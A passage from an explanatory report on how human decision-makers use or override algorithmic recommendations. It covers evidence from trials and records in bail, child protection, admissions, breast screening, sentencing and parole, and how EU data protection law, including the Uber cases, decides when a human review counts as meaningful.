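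The same method works for any system that can make a recommendation from the case file. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried it on Llama 3, an open language model now well behind the best, and found that its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

They also found that showing the judge the tool's recommendation would have been worthwhile only in the few cases with high scores and a warning of violence, and this would have cut errors by only about one percentage point.

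The full trial had much the same result. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the recommendations shifted decisions a little. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45 per cent were released on a signature when the tool was available and 58 per cent when it was not. But among all arrestees, 28 per cent committed a new crime when the tool was available and 27 per cent when it was not, and the tool made no significant difference to missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

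Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. People with high scores behaved only slightly worse than people with low ones, so the scores gave the judge little useful information. Bail itself also seemed to have little effect, as they estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of arrestees. If that is right, even perfect advice could hardly have reduced crime.

The scoring of cash bail also weakens the comparison between the judge and the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would otherwise commit a crime, even if that person would pay the bail and commit the crime anyway. They acknowledge that their measure depends only on what would happen if the person were released without payment.

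### Child protection in Colorado

The most encouraging trial took place in a Colorado county, where teams of social workers decide each morning which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022. For a random half of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The team could ignore the score, and its members had to agree on a decision. About 170 workers took part, whereas the early bail data came from a single judge.

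The software calculated the score from several hundred facts, mostly about the family's past contact with child protection. It did not use the new allegation. The workers could already look up nearly all the facts it used, so the score gave them little more than a quick summary of the family's history.

Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. This result is only suggestive, because chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not this way of combining them. The largest change was among the worst-affected children, with the share in the top 1 per cent of the index falling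 by about 60 per cent, but the researchers had not planned this test.

The result is more believable because children did no better than those in the comparison group when workers tried to see the score but the system was temporarily unavailable. This happened in 11 per cent of the cases that should have had a score.

The teams investigated about 30 per cent of reports whether or not they had the score. With the score, they investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those who were well, but they did not investigate more high-scoring children. It is not immediately clear how a score can improve decisions if people don't act on it.

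Grimon and Mills found a likely explanation in the teams' notes. When teams could see the score, they seem to have talked more about family structure and changes in the family's circumstances. The score apparently saved them effort in piecing together the family's history, so they could put more into assessing the new allegation, which was not among the software's inputs. The gains were also concentrated in complicated cases, including those where workers had said they were unsure.

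The workers also had good reasons to depart from the score, because it predicted how much danger a child was in, while they had to judge whether a visit would help. A child with no history of contact gets a low score, but state law requires an investigation if someone makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse. Another child may have a long history and a high score even though the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse. The authorities had also investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children within the past year, so another visit might have achieved little.

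For legal and practical reasons, the trial could not include an arm in which the software decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed. They also tested whether forcing teams to investigate every child above a certain score would have helped. From both analyses, they conclude that workers with the score probably did better than the score alone would have. This is some of the best field evidence of complementarity, but it is an estimate, because the score alone never decided a real case.

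The findings on race are much less certain. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children. With the score, the gap almost disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison could have had as few as 23.

A newer trial suggests that a score can also help more directly. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 referrals of children in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer attention, with or without a score. Here the score did lead to more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and it reduced later reports of maltreatment.

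Later reports are a weaker measure of harm than hospital visits, because they depend on who is watching the child. A child in foster care may also be reported less often simply because the child no longer lives at home. In Colorado, the score had no clear effect on the number of repeat reports, even though hospital visits fell. Grimon and Mills think such reports are a noisy measure, so the two trials' results may differ less than they seem to.

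### A college that showed different scores

In these trials, some officials saw no score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether it matters which score an official sees. They worked with a selective US university in its 2021–22 admissions round, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications and made the final decisions themselves.

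Two models with similar overall accuracy can disagree about the same applicant because of a minor choice, such as which past years of data their developers used. Lee and colleagues built two such models, which gave different scores to more than 70 per cent of applicants, and randomised which model's score the officer saw. This avoided the ethical problem of deliberately showing officers worse scores, which would have harmed real applicants.

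On average, applicants with the more favourable score were no more likely to get in, even when the two models disagreed widely. This should reassure anyone who worries that a developer's arbitrary choice could decide someone's future, but it may also mean that the officers paid little attention to the scores. The experiment can't show whether they did, because officers saw a score for every application and there were no unscored applications for comparison.

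It can't show whether the officers decided well either. An admissions decision has no agreed right answer, since a university is also trying to put together a varied class. The models predicted which applicants past officers would have admitted, so an officer could mainly learn from a score what her predecessors would probably have done. She also had the essays and recommendation letters, and may well have relied on those.

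### Breast screening with fewer readings

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to standard Swedish screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to a group in which AI software determined how many radiologists read each one. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software also gave the radiologists advice on the scans. Radiologists made the decisions in both groups.

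*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an early safety check on the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard reading, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The false-alarm rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups.

Later results were better. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. They also had 44 per cent less reading work, which would mean about 1,120 readings per 1,000 women instead of 2,000.

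Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have caused illness. A better test is how many cancers appear between one screening and the next, since these include the ones that radiologists missed. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer cancers between screenings. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial's aim on this measure was to check that AI did not make things worse. Screening with AI also caught a significantly larger share of all cancers, and screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups.

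MASAI is strong evidence for a form of selective review in which every scan gets one human reader and the riskiest get two. But the trial changed both how scans were chosen for a second reading and what advice readers received, so its results can't show how much each change contributed to the benefit.

MASAI also did not test whether software could clear the low-scoring scans without a radiologist. A study of past mammograms, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, gives some idea of the risk. The version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. If nobody had read the other scans, the remaining 12.9 per cent would have gone unnoticed at that screening. A newer version would have cut this to 6.5 per cent, so the argument for keeping a reader on every scan, as MASAI did, gets weaker as the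 software improves but does not disappear.

Software can also serve as an extra reader rather than a replacement for one. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Scans that the software scored highly enough went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This arrangement did better than the usual two readers. The study was not a randomised trial, and the arrangement saves no reading time, but it keeps the software from influencing the radiologists' readings.

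### How people change with use

A radiologist may use AI differently in her third year than in her first week. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reports that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of AI assistance dealt with such changes in use over time.

Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects. As an invented example, suppose that doctors who have never used an AI diagnose 80 per cent of patients correctly. Doctors using one for the first time get 86 per cent right, and those who have used it for a year get 82 per cent right because they now check less. If the hospital then switches the AI off, the experienced users get only 76 per cent right.

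The immediate effect, which is all a week-long trial would measure, is a gain of 6 points. The habituation effect, which is the change that comes from getting used to the AI, is a loss of 4 points. Together they give a global effect of 2 points, which is what matters to a hospital planning to use the AI permanently. The skilling effect, which compares doctors who have lost the AI with doctors who never had it, is also a loss of 4 points.

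As doctors get used to the AI, they may also learn to catch its mistakes, in which case a short trial makes the AI look worse than it is. Or people may come to ignore it. Lee and colleagues cite research that found judges in Virginia used sentencing scores less over time.

Longer trials don't automatically solve the problem. Many of them show each decision-maker the AI's advice in a random half of their cases. Decision-makers who come to depend on the advice do worse in the cases without it, which makes the AI seem more helpful than it is. If they instead learn from the advice and apply what they learn to all their cases, the AI seems less helpful than it is.

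The bail trial had this design. Imai and colleagues found no sign that earlier cases affected later ones, but they accept that their test may have been too weak to detect such effects. Grimon and Mills kept each family in the same group whenever someone reported it again, but the same workers dealt with both groups. The benefit was about the same in the first three quarters of the sample and seemed to vanish in the last quarter. This may be because the researchers had less time to see those children's hospital visits, or because workers had begun to use the score differently, and the trial can't rule out either explanation.

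Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some decision-makers always have the AI, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at random dates. Comparing new users with experienced ones gives the habituation effect, and comparing people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it gives the skilling effect. The design makes the estimates less precise and requires many decision-makers, so a county with one bail judge could not use it.

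### What the person knew

Unlike many reviewers, the Colorado workers knew that the score summarised a family's past and left out the new allegation, and their supervisors still described it correctly when the trial ended. A worker who saw a high score and then heard a worrying allegation could therefore reasonably treat the two as separate evidence, whereas the radiologists who double-counted the AI's opinion could not.

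The workers also discussed each case in a group, and Grimon and Mills think this may have helped. Their trial did not test this, because it included no cases without a group discussion. A county that gave the same score to a single official might get a different result.

The bail judge could also consider facts that were not in the score, such as signs of remorse, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give as an example. It is harder to tell whether such facts helped. The judge made fewer needless demands for cash than the tool would have, but the judge may only have been more lenient in general. The county could also have made the tool more lenient by changing the formula that turns scores into recommendations. It would be fairer to set the tool to demand cash as often as the judge did, and then check which of them chose the right people.

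The MASAI radiologists helped, mostly without special information, because they could look at the same scan independently and because the software assigned second looks where they were most likely to find something.

Contact with the person may be worth more than either of these. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advisers, who could ask students what was wrong, used software to spot those in difficulty. By the trial's estimate, about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on information the software did not have.

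## What records of human overrides show

Most offices that use a recommendation system never run a trial, but many store each recommendation with the decision that followed. These records can cover years of ordinary work by dozens of officials. The overrides in them are easy to count, but it is much harder to tell whether they were right.

### Outcomes nobody sees

When a judge jailed someone the algorithm would have released, nobody knows who was right, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. The Dane County trial had the same problem.

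Judges may jail some defendants for good reasons that the score doesn't reflect, such as a threat to a witness. If so, assuming that these defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score makes the algorithm look safer than it is.

Researchers can get around much of this problem where a rota assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 950 defendants, and 133 of them misbehave, meaning they miss court or are arrested again. Anywhere from none to all of the 50 she jailed would have misbehaved if released, so the total for her 1,000 defendants would have been between 133 and 183. The strict judge's total should be much the same, because chance decided who went to which judge. She releases 700 defendants, and 90 of them misbehave. So between 43 and 93 of the 300 she jailed would have misbehaved if released.

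In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) plot each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants the judge releases, then extend the line to a judge who releases everybody. This gives a single estimate instead of a range, but it relies on the pattern continuing beyond the most lenient judges. The extension is fairly short here because many of the judges release nearly everyone with a low score.

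### Aims the score leaves out

An override can also reflect a different aim rather than a mistake about what the defendant will do. A judge may be more lenient than the tool's designers, care more about violence than about missed hearings, or not want to jail a nineteen-year-old.

Angelova and colleagues account for leniency by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, they compare her with an algorithm that releases the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. She can then do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants differently, not by being more lenient than the tool's designers.

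Other aims are harder to rule out, but Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, offers a test that allows for some of them. The researcher lists the facts that a judge might care about for their own sake, such as the defendant's race and age, and assumes that all other recorded facts matter only because they help to predict behaviour. Suppose that, among defendants of the same race and age, a judge releases people with long records of missed hearings, and 40 per cent of them fail to appear. She also jails people with short records, of whom at most 25 per cent would have failed to appear. She has ranked the two groups in the wrong order, and no private information could justify that ranking.

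The test needs that initial list. Rambachan proves that without it, some combination of preferences and private information could explain any pattern of decisions.

### Bail judges in one city

The 2025 study by Angelova and colleagues in the *Review of Economic Studies* is the most detailed analysis of overrides so far. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A risk tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6, separately for the chance of missing court and the chance of a new arrest. It then recommended release or detention, and the judge could override the recommendation for any reason.

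The judges overrode the tool in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it would have released, and released 54 per cent of those it would have detained.

These overrides mostly made decisions worse. Among released defendants, the rate of misconduct (a missed hearing or a new arrest) was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while 10 per cent did better. About 69 per cent did worse than they would have by picking the same number of people at random.

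The researchers also observe that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate from 15.9 to 14.7 per cent. That rate counts only people who are free, so it can fall even as the total amount of misconduct rises. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and for every 1,000 people arrested, about 132 later missed a hearing or were arrested again. Releasing all 1,000 would have raised that number to 147 and kept 170 more people out of jail.

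The law in this city requires judges to consider only misconduct, but they may have had other aims. The results were similar, however, when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent ones. They were also similar within groups of defendants of the same race, age, education or seriousness of charge, with at least 74 per cent of judges doing worse than the algorithm in every group. If judges were simply more lenient with young defendants, the results would not show this pattern.

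Luck is not a good explanation either. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after they allowed for statistical noise. However, the estimates for individual judges are imprecise, so the researchers can't reliably identify the one judge in about ten who beats the algorithm.

The judge in the Dane County trial compared well with a different tool, so bail judges may not all override tools badly.

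### What set the better judges apart

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups to study the differences. Their "high-skill" group contains every judge with more than a 10 per cent chance of beating the algorithm, so it probably includes some who didn't beat it. The comparisons below are therefore suggestive, although several of the differences are large.

The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, the only statistically significant difference by background.

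The high-skill and low-skill judges did differ in how they used facts that the tool ignored. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions using only the tool's own inputs, such as age and past arrests, which left out everything else the judges knew. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so their other information must have helped them, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs.

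The low-skill judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact strongly predicts misconduct. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, which does predict misconduct. They also required money bail more often, by about 10 percentage points among defendants with the same score. The high-skill judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

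Recent events also affected the two groups differently. After hearing the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, low-skill judges lowered their release rate by about 6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while high-skill judges barely changed theirs. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendant.

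In a survey, the low-skill judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the high-skill judges put more on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

The judges did this without long conversations with defendants. They generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The report listed many facts that the score left out, and a good judge could pick out the useful ones. Reading a report also takes much less time than the case discussions in Colorado or the advisers' conversations with students at Georgia State.

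Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching other judges to focus on the facts that the best ones use. This is worth trying, but the study didn't test it. A court could also take away the discretion of its weakest judges, but the imprecise estimates make those judges hard to identify.

### Errors at the extremes

Two studies of New York City test whether judges predict badly. They compare judges' decisions with predictions from models that the researchers built, so they measure errors rather than overrides.

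*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimates that an algorithm could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. Both estimates come from simulations in which the algorithm decides alone, rather than advising judges who may override it.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied Rambachan's test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013. At least 20 per cent of them made systematic mistakes in predicting who would miss court. The true share may be higher, because the test counts a judge as mistaken only if no private information could explain the decisions. When the outcome also included new arrests, the figure was at least 64 per cent.

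The judges who failed the test treated very safe and very risky defendants too much alike. Each judge's largest errors concerned defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. When the researchers tested only decisions about the defendants in between, every judge passed.

In a 2022 draft of the paper, Rambachan simulated using an algorithm in place of the judges who made mistakes, but only for defendants at the two extremes. On a measure that combines missed hearings and jailing, results never got worse and improved by up to 20 per cent. Replacing these judges in all their cases could make results up to 25 per cent worse, depending on how much harm one assigns to needless detention. A court using selective review would therefore give its judges the middle cases. Many institutions instead reserve human attention for the people with the highest scores, because they consider the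 stakes highest there.

The result depends on an assumption about which facts judges care about for their own sake. If a judge is lenient to parents and the assumed list of such facts omits parenthood, the test may classify her leniency as a mistake. New York changed its bail law in 2019, so today's judges may behave differently from those studied.

### When a judge disagrees with the policy

Virginia's experience with sentencing shows how much aims can matter. In the early 2000s, the state began scoring people convicted of non-violent felonies so that courts could keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed sentences but brought no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

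The tool's recommendations influenced judges' sentences. The 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac compares defendants just on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation of diversion, meaning a sentence outside jail or prison. The two groups were otherwise nearly identical, but those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed the cut-off. Still, judges diverted fewer than half of all the people the tool recommended for diversion.

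Youth explains much of the disagreement. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had followed the tool completely, young defendants' chance of being locked up would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', whereas it actually rose by 4.

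Sentencing judges may lawfully consider blame as well as risk, so many of these overrides were not errors, even though an analysis based only on reoffending would count them as errors. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research on judges, including the work of Kleinberg and colleagues, may therefore have exaggerated how badly judges predict. This objection is strong for sentencing but weaker for the mid-Atlantic bail judges, who did worse than the algorithm among both young and older defendants.

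In the courts that relied most on the scores, judges using their discretion were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. The sentencing gap between Black and white defendants grew in those courts, but not in the state as a whole.

### Hiring, child protection and parole

Evidence from outside the courts is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that hiring managers with high override rates ended up with worse employees. But someone who overrides often isn't necessarily bad at it, since the bail judges' override rates did not predict how well they did.

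Evidence from doctors is mixed, and it concerns departures from written guidelines rather than software. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable medical justification. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more.

The best results come from child protection. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) cites two studies in which caseworkers' overrides may have improved accuracy and reduced racial disparities. Both concern the staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which calls about children to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied decisions made when a technical fault had given some families the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it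 could require a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, so something else in the case must have made them doubt the score.

Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The algorithm would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the county's investigation rates for Black and white children, and the staff reduced it to 9 per cent. The comparison doesn't show whether the staff were more accurate than the algorithm in choosing which children to investigate.

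Parole officers in Georgia decide how closely to supervise people leaving prison. A tool scores each person from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines 8,352 people whose scores were close to a boundary between levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than the tool recommended for 1,254 of them and lighter supervision for 941, an override rate of about 26 per cent.

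Overrides to stricter supervision reduced reoffending, while overrides to lighter supervision had no significant effect. Assamidanov and Powell take this as a sign that officers noticed things the tool had missed. Powell worked for the agency they studied. But close supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anybody. To show that the officers chose well, researchers would have to compare the people the officers picked with others randomly assigned the same extra supervision. The result for lighter supervision may be more useful because it suggests that the agency could save staff time with little increase in reoffending, although finding no significant effect does not prove there is none.

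### Overrides that leave no record

All these studies assume that the records show when a person has departed from the software. Riley spoke to 74 people who work in or around pretrial services in the United States, and many described changing the result without a formal override.

In Virginia, a pretrial officer who disagrees with the bail tool can recommend something else and explain why in writing. The officer can also change the tool's inputs. One input is whether the defendant has a job, which the rules define as at least 20 hours of work a week. An officer told Riley that he didn't care whether the work was on the books, because he thought the point of the question was how people spend their time. A stricter colleague might score the same defendant as unemployed. The judge would then see a different score, but neither officer's choice would be recorded as an override.

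Sometimes a defendant has no score. Officers suspected that some jail staff avoided the trouble of arranging interviews by reporting that defendants had declined them, when nobody had properly offered one. A judge may take the missing score as a sign that the defendant refused to cooperate.

An agency that counts only formal overrides can wrongly conclude that its staff follow the tool when they have learned to influence its output.

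### Why some people override often and others almost never

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that studies of courts commonly find high override rates, which they consider one likely reason that risk tools have had at most modest effects there. In other institutions, the problem is that staff rarely override the tool. At Poland's job centres, advisers changed the algorithm's classification of unemployed people in fewer than 1 case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again. Officers kept its risk level about 95 per cent of the time, according to an outside audit by the Eticas Foundation.

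| Setting | Share of recommendations overridden |
|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic bail, tool recommended detention | 54% |
| Virginia sentencing, tool recommended diversion | More than half |
| Georgia parole, scores near a boundary | 26% |
| Mid-Atlantic bail, tool recommended release | 12% |
| VioGén, Spain | About 5% |
| Job centres, Poland | Under 1% |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because a tool that usually recommends what people would have done anyway will have a low override rate even if they judge each case independently. This partly explains the two figures for bail. Judges there are supposed to release most defendants, so they were more likely to disagree with a recommendation to detain.

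Lack of time probably leads people to accept recommendations automatically mainly when they would have to go and find a reason to disagree. The Polish advisers had heavy workloads and low override rates. But bail judges also work fast, and they overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. They had a report full of other facts and the authority to act on them.

Reviewers can also have something to lose by disagreeing. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a theoretical paper by McLaughlin and Spiess, treats a recommendation as a default that people are reluctant to depart from, even when they learn nothing new from it. For example, a doctor may fear the consequences of ignoring a recommended procedure. Some Polish managers discouraged or forbade changes, so an adviser who made one risked trouble with her employer, whereas a judge has no manager who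 can forbid an override.

Judges worry about blame, and a natural experiment in Kentucky suggests how much this can affect their decisions. Judges there could already see whether a tool rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law began recommending that they not demand money bail from anyone rated low or moderate risk. The tool calculated risk as before, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about defendants.

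*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that decisions not to demand money rose by about 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk ones. Part of this rise may have come from the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously used in only about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, she attributes a rise of 30 to 40 per cent among defendants near the cut-off to the recommendation itself, which should have had no effect if judges cared only about information.

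Her explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges faced for mistakes. A judge's mistake becomes visible only when the judge is lenient (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). Before the law took effect, judges took all the blame for a bad release, but afterwards they could say that they had followed the legislature's recommendation. Some judges may instead have complied because they thought the legislature was entitled to set the policy, and it is hard to separate the two motives in the data.

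Virginia's judges described the same fear in interviews with Stevenson and Doleac. The state also introduced a risk tool for people convicted of sex offences that was designed to recommend only longer sentences, never shorter ones, but sentences for this group fell. Stevenson and Doleac hypothesise that low scores gave political protection to judges who had already wanted to be more lenient.

Fear of blame can also lead judges to follow harsher recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, so their override rate fell. They returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants changed little.

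## What the law counts as a human decision

The Polish job-centre advisers formally decided every case, but they changed fewer than 1 in 100 classifications. Whether the law counts these as human decisions matters to the unemployed person, because many statutes apply their strictest rules only to decisions that a machine makes alone. Courts and regulators therefore need a way to tell whether a reviewer made the decision or only approved it.

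### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. It restricts decisions that an organisation bases solely on automated processing, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with significant effects, so Article 22 would cover the woman at the bank if no underwriter handled her application.

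An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The organisation must also give them meaningful information about how the system works. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that this means explaining the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied. An organisation that considers these a trade secret must put that claim to a court or regulator.

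If a person makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply. European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in 2017 with guidelines that require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". In the guidelines' example, which Zwenne (2022) quotes in lecture slides on profiling, software produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before making the final decision. Under the guidelines, that decision is not solely automated. The other factors matter because a reviewer who considers only the recommendation has nothing to weigh against it.

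### Authority, competence, facts and time

The guidelines call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), guidance from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), turns this into practical advice. Under the draft, as summarised in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), reviewers must really be able to overrule the algorithm, and must do so when a case warrants it. By that standard, the Polish advisers whose managers forbade overrides had no authority, whatever the official rules allowed.

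Competence means understanding both the subject and the software. An underwriter needs to know what makes a borrower reliable, and also that a predicted risk of 12 per cent is close to the bank's cut-off of 10.

The reviewer also needs access to the facts. The final Dutch guidance of July 2025 requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. An underwriter who sees only the word "refuse" can't consider those factors.

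Legislators have paid less attention to time. Neither Article 22 nor the EU AI Act's article on human oversight mentions how long a review should take. But an underwriter who has only ten seconds can make little use of full authority or a complete file. Time is also the easiest of the four to check, because a regulator can divide the hours a company paid for by the number of cases its reviewers closed.

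None of these tests measures whether the reviewer improves decisions. The mid-Atlantic bail judges had the authority to override their tool and a report full of facts, and most of them still did worse than the tool, though they clearly made the decisions themselves. A finding of meaningful human involvement therefore determines which rules apply to a decision, but it is little evidence of whether the decision was right.

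### When a score is the decision

Two companies can also split a decision so that neither seems to automate it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates scores that banks use when deciding whether to lend. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her only general information, arguing that it merely advised the banks, which made the decisions.

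The Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract with someone. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

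After this ruling, Article 22 may still apply to the credit agency even if an underwriter at the bank handles the application, depending on how she uses the agency's score. If she refuses nearly everyone who scores badly, the agency has probably made the decision before she sees the application.

The court did not say exactly how much reliance is too much. Heavy reliance is sometimes sensible, as it was for the fact-checkers when GPT-4o was fairly confident. An underwriter who learned to rely on an accurate score might make better decisions but also make the score more likely to count as an automated decision.

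Rates of agreement can mislead as well, since the Dane County judge's decisions usually matched the bail tool's recommendations even when the judge hadn't seen them. It would be more useful to know what else a reviewer looked at and whether that ever changed her mind.

### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

A case against Uber shows what a company may have to prove. Four drivers lost their accounts after Uber's systems flagged them for suspected fraud, and they argued that no person had meaningfully considered their cases. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021.

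In 2023, however, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

The court expected Uber to supply the proof. This matters because drivers can't see what happens in Uber's offices. A company that wants to rely on its reviewers therefore needs records of what they saw and what they could do about it. The court also considered whether anyone had heard the drivers, which made the test of access to the facts somewhat more concrete. A reviewer who has only the software's evidence of fraud may be unable to tell a cheat from a driver with an innocent explanation.

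In related cases, drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, used their right of access under the GDPR to find out how the platforms' software affected their work. The appeal court ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023) records a later order for Uber to pay that sum to dismissed drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply.

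### The €825 million fine

In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software automatically suspended drivers when it flagged possible fraud or when their customer ratings fell too low, and it permanently removed them if the ratings stayed low.

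The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case because it began with complaints from 171 French drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the Dutch finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

The regulator thus found no human review, whereas the appeal court had considered a review that Uber could not show was meaningful. The fine is a warning to employers that let software alone cut off someone's income, but it doesn't establish how much review would have been enough. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at the cases first. The order matters because a driver loses her income from Uber while she waits to get her account back.

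Uber has appealed the fine. As Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company called it disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews. The regulator's and Uber's accounts could both be true if people reviewed suspensions only after the software had imposed them. The fine may be reduced or annulled. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR.

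### Proposals to loosen Article 22

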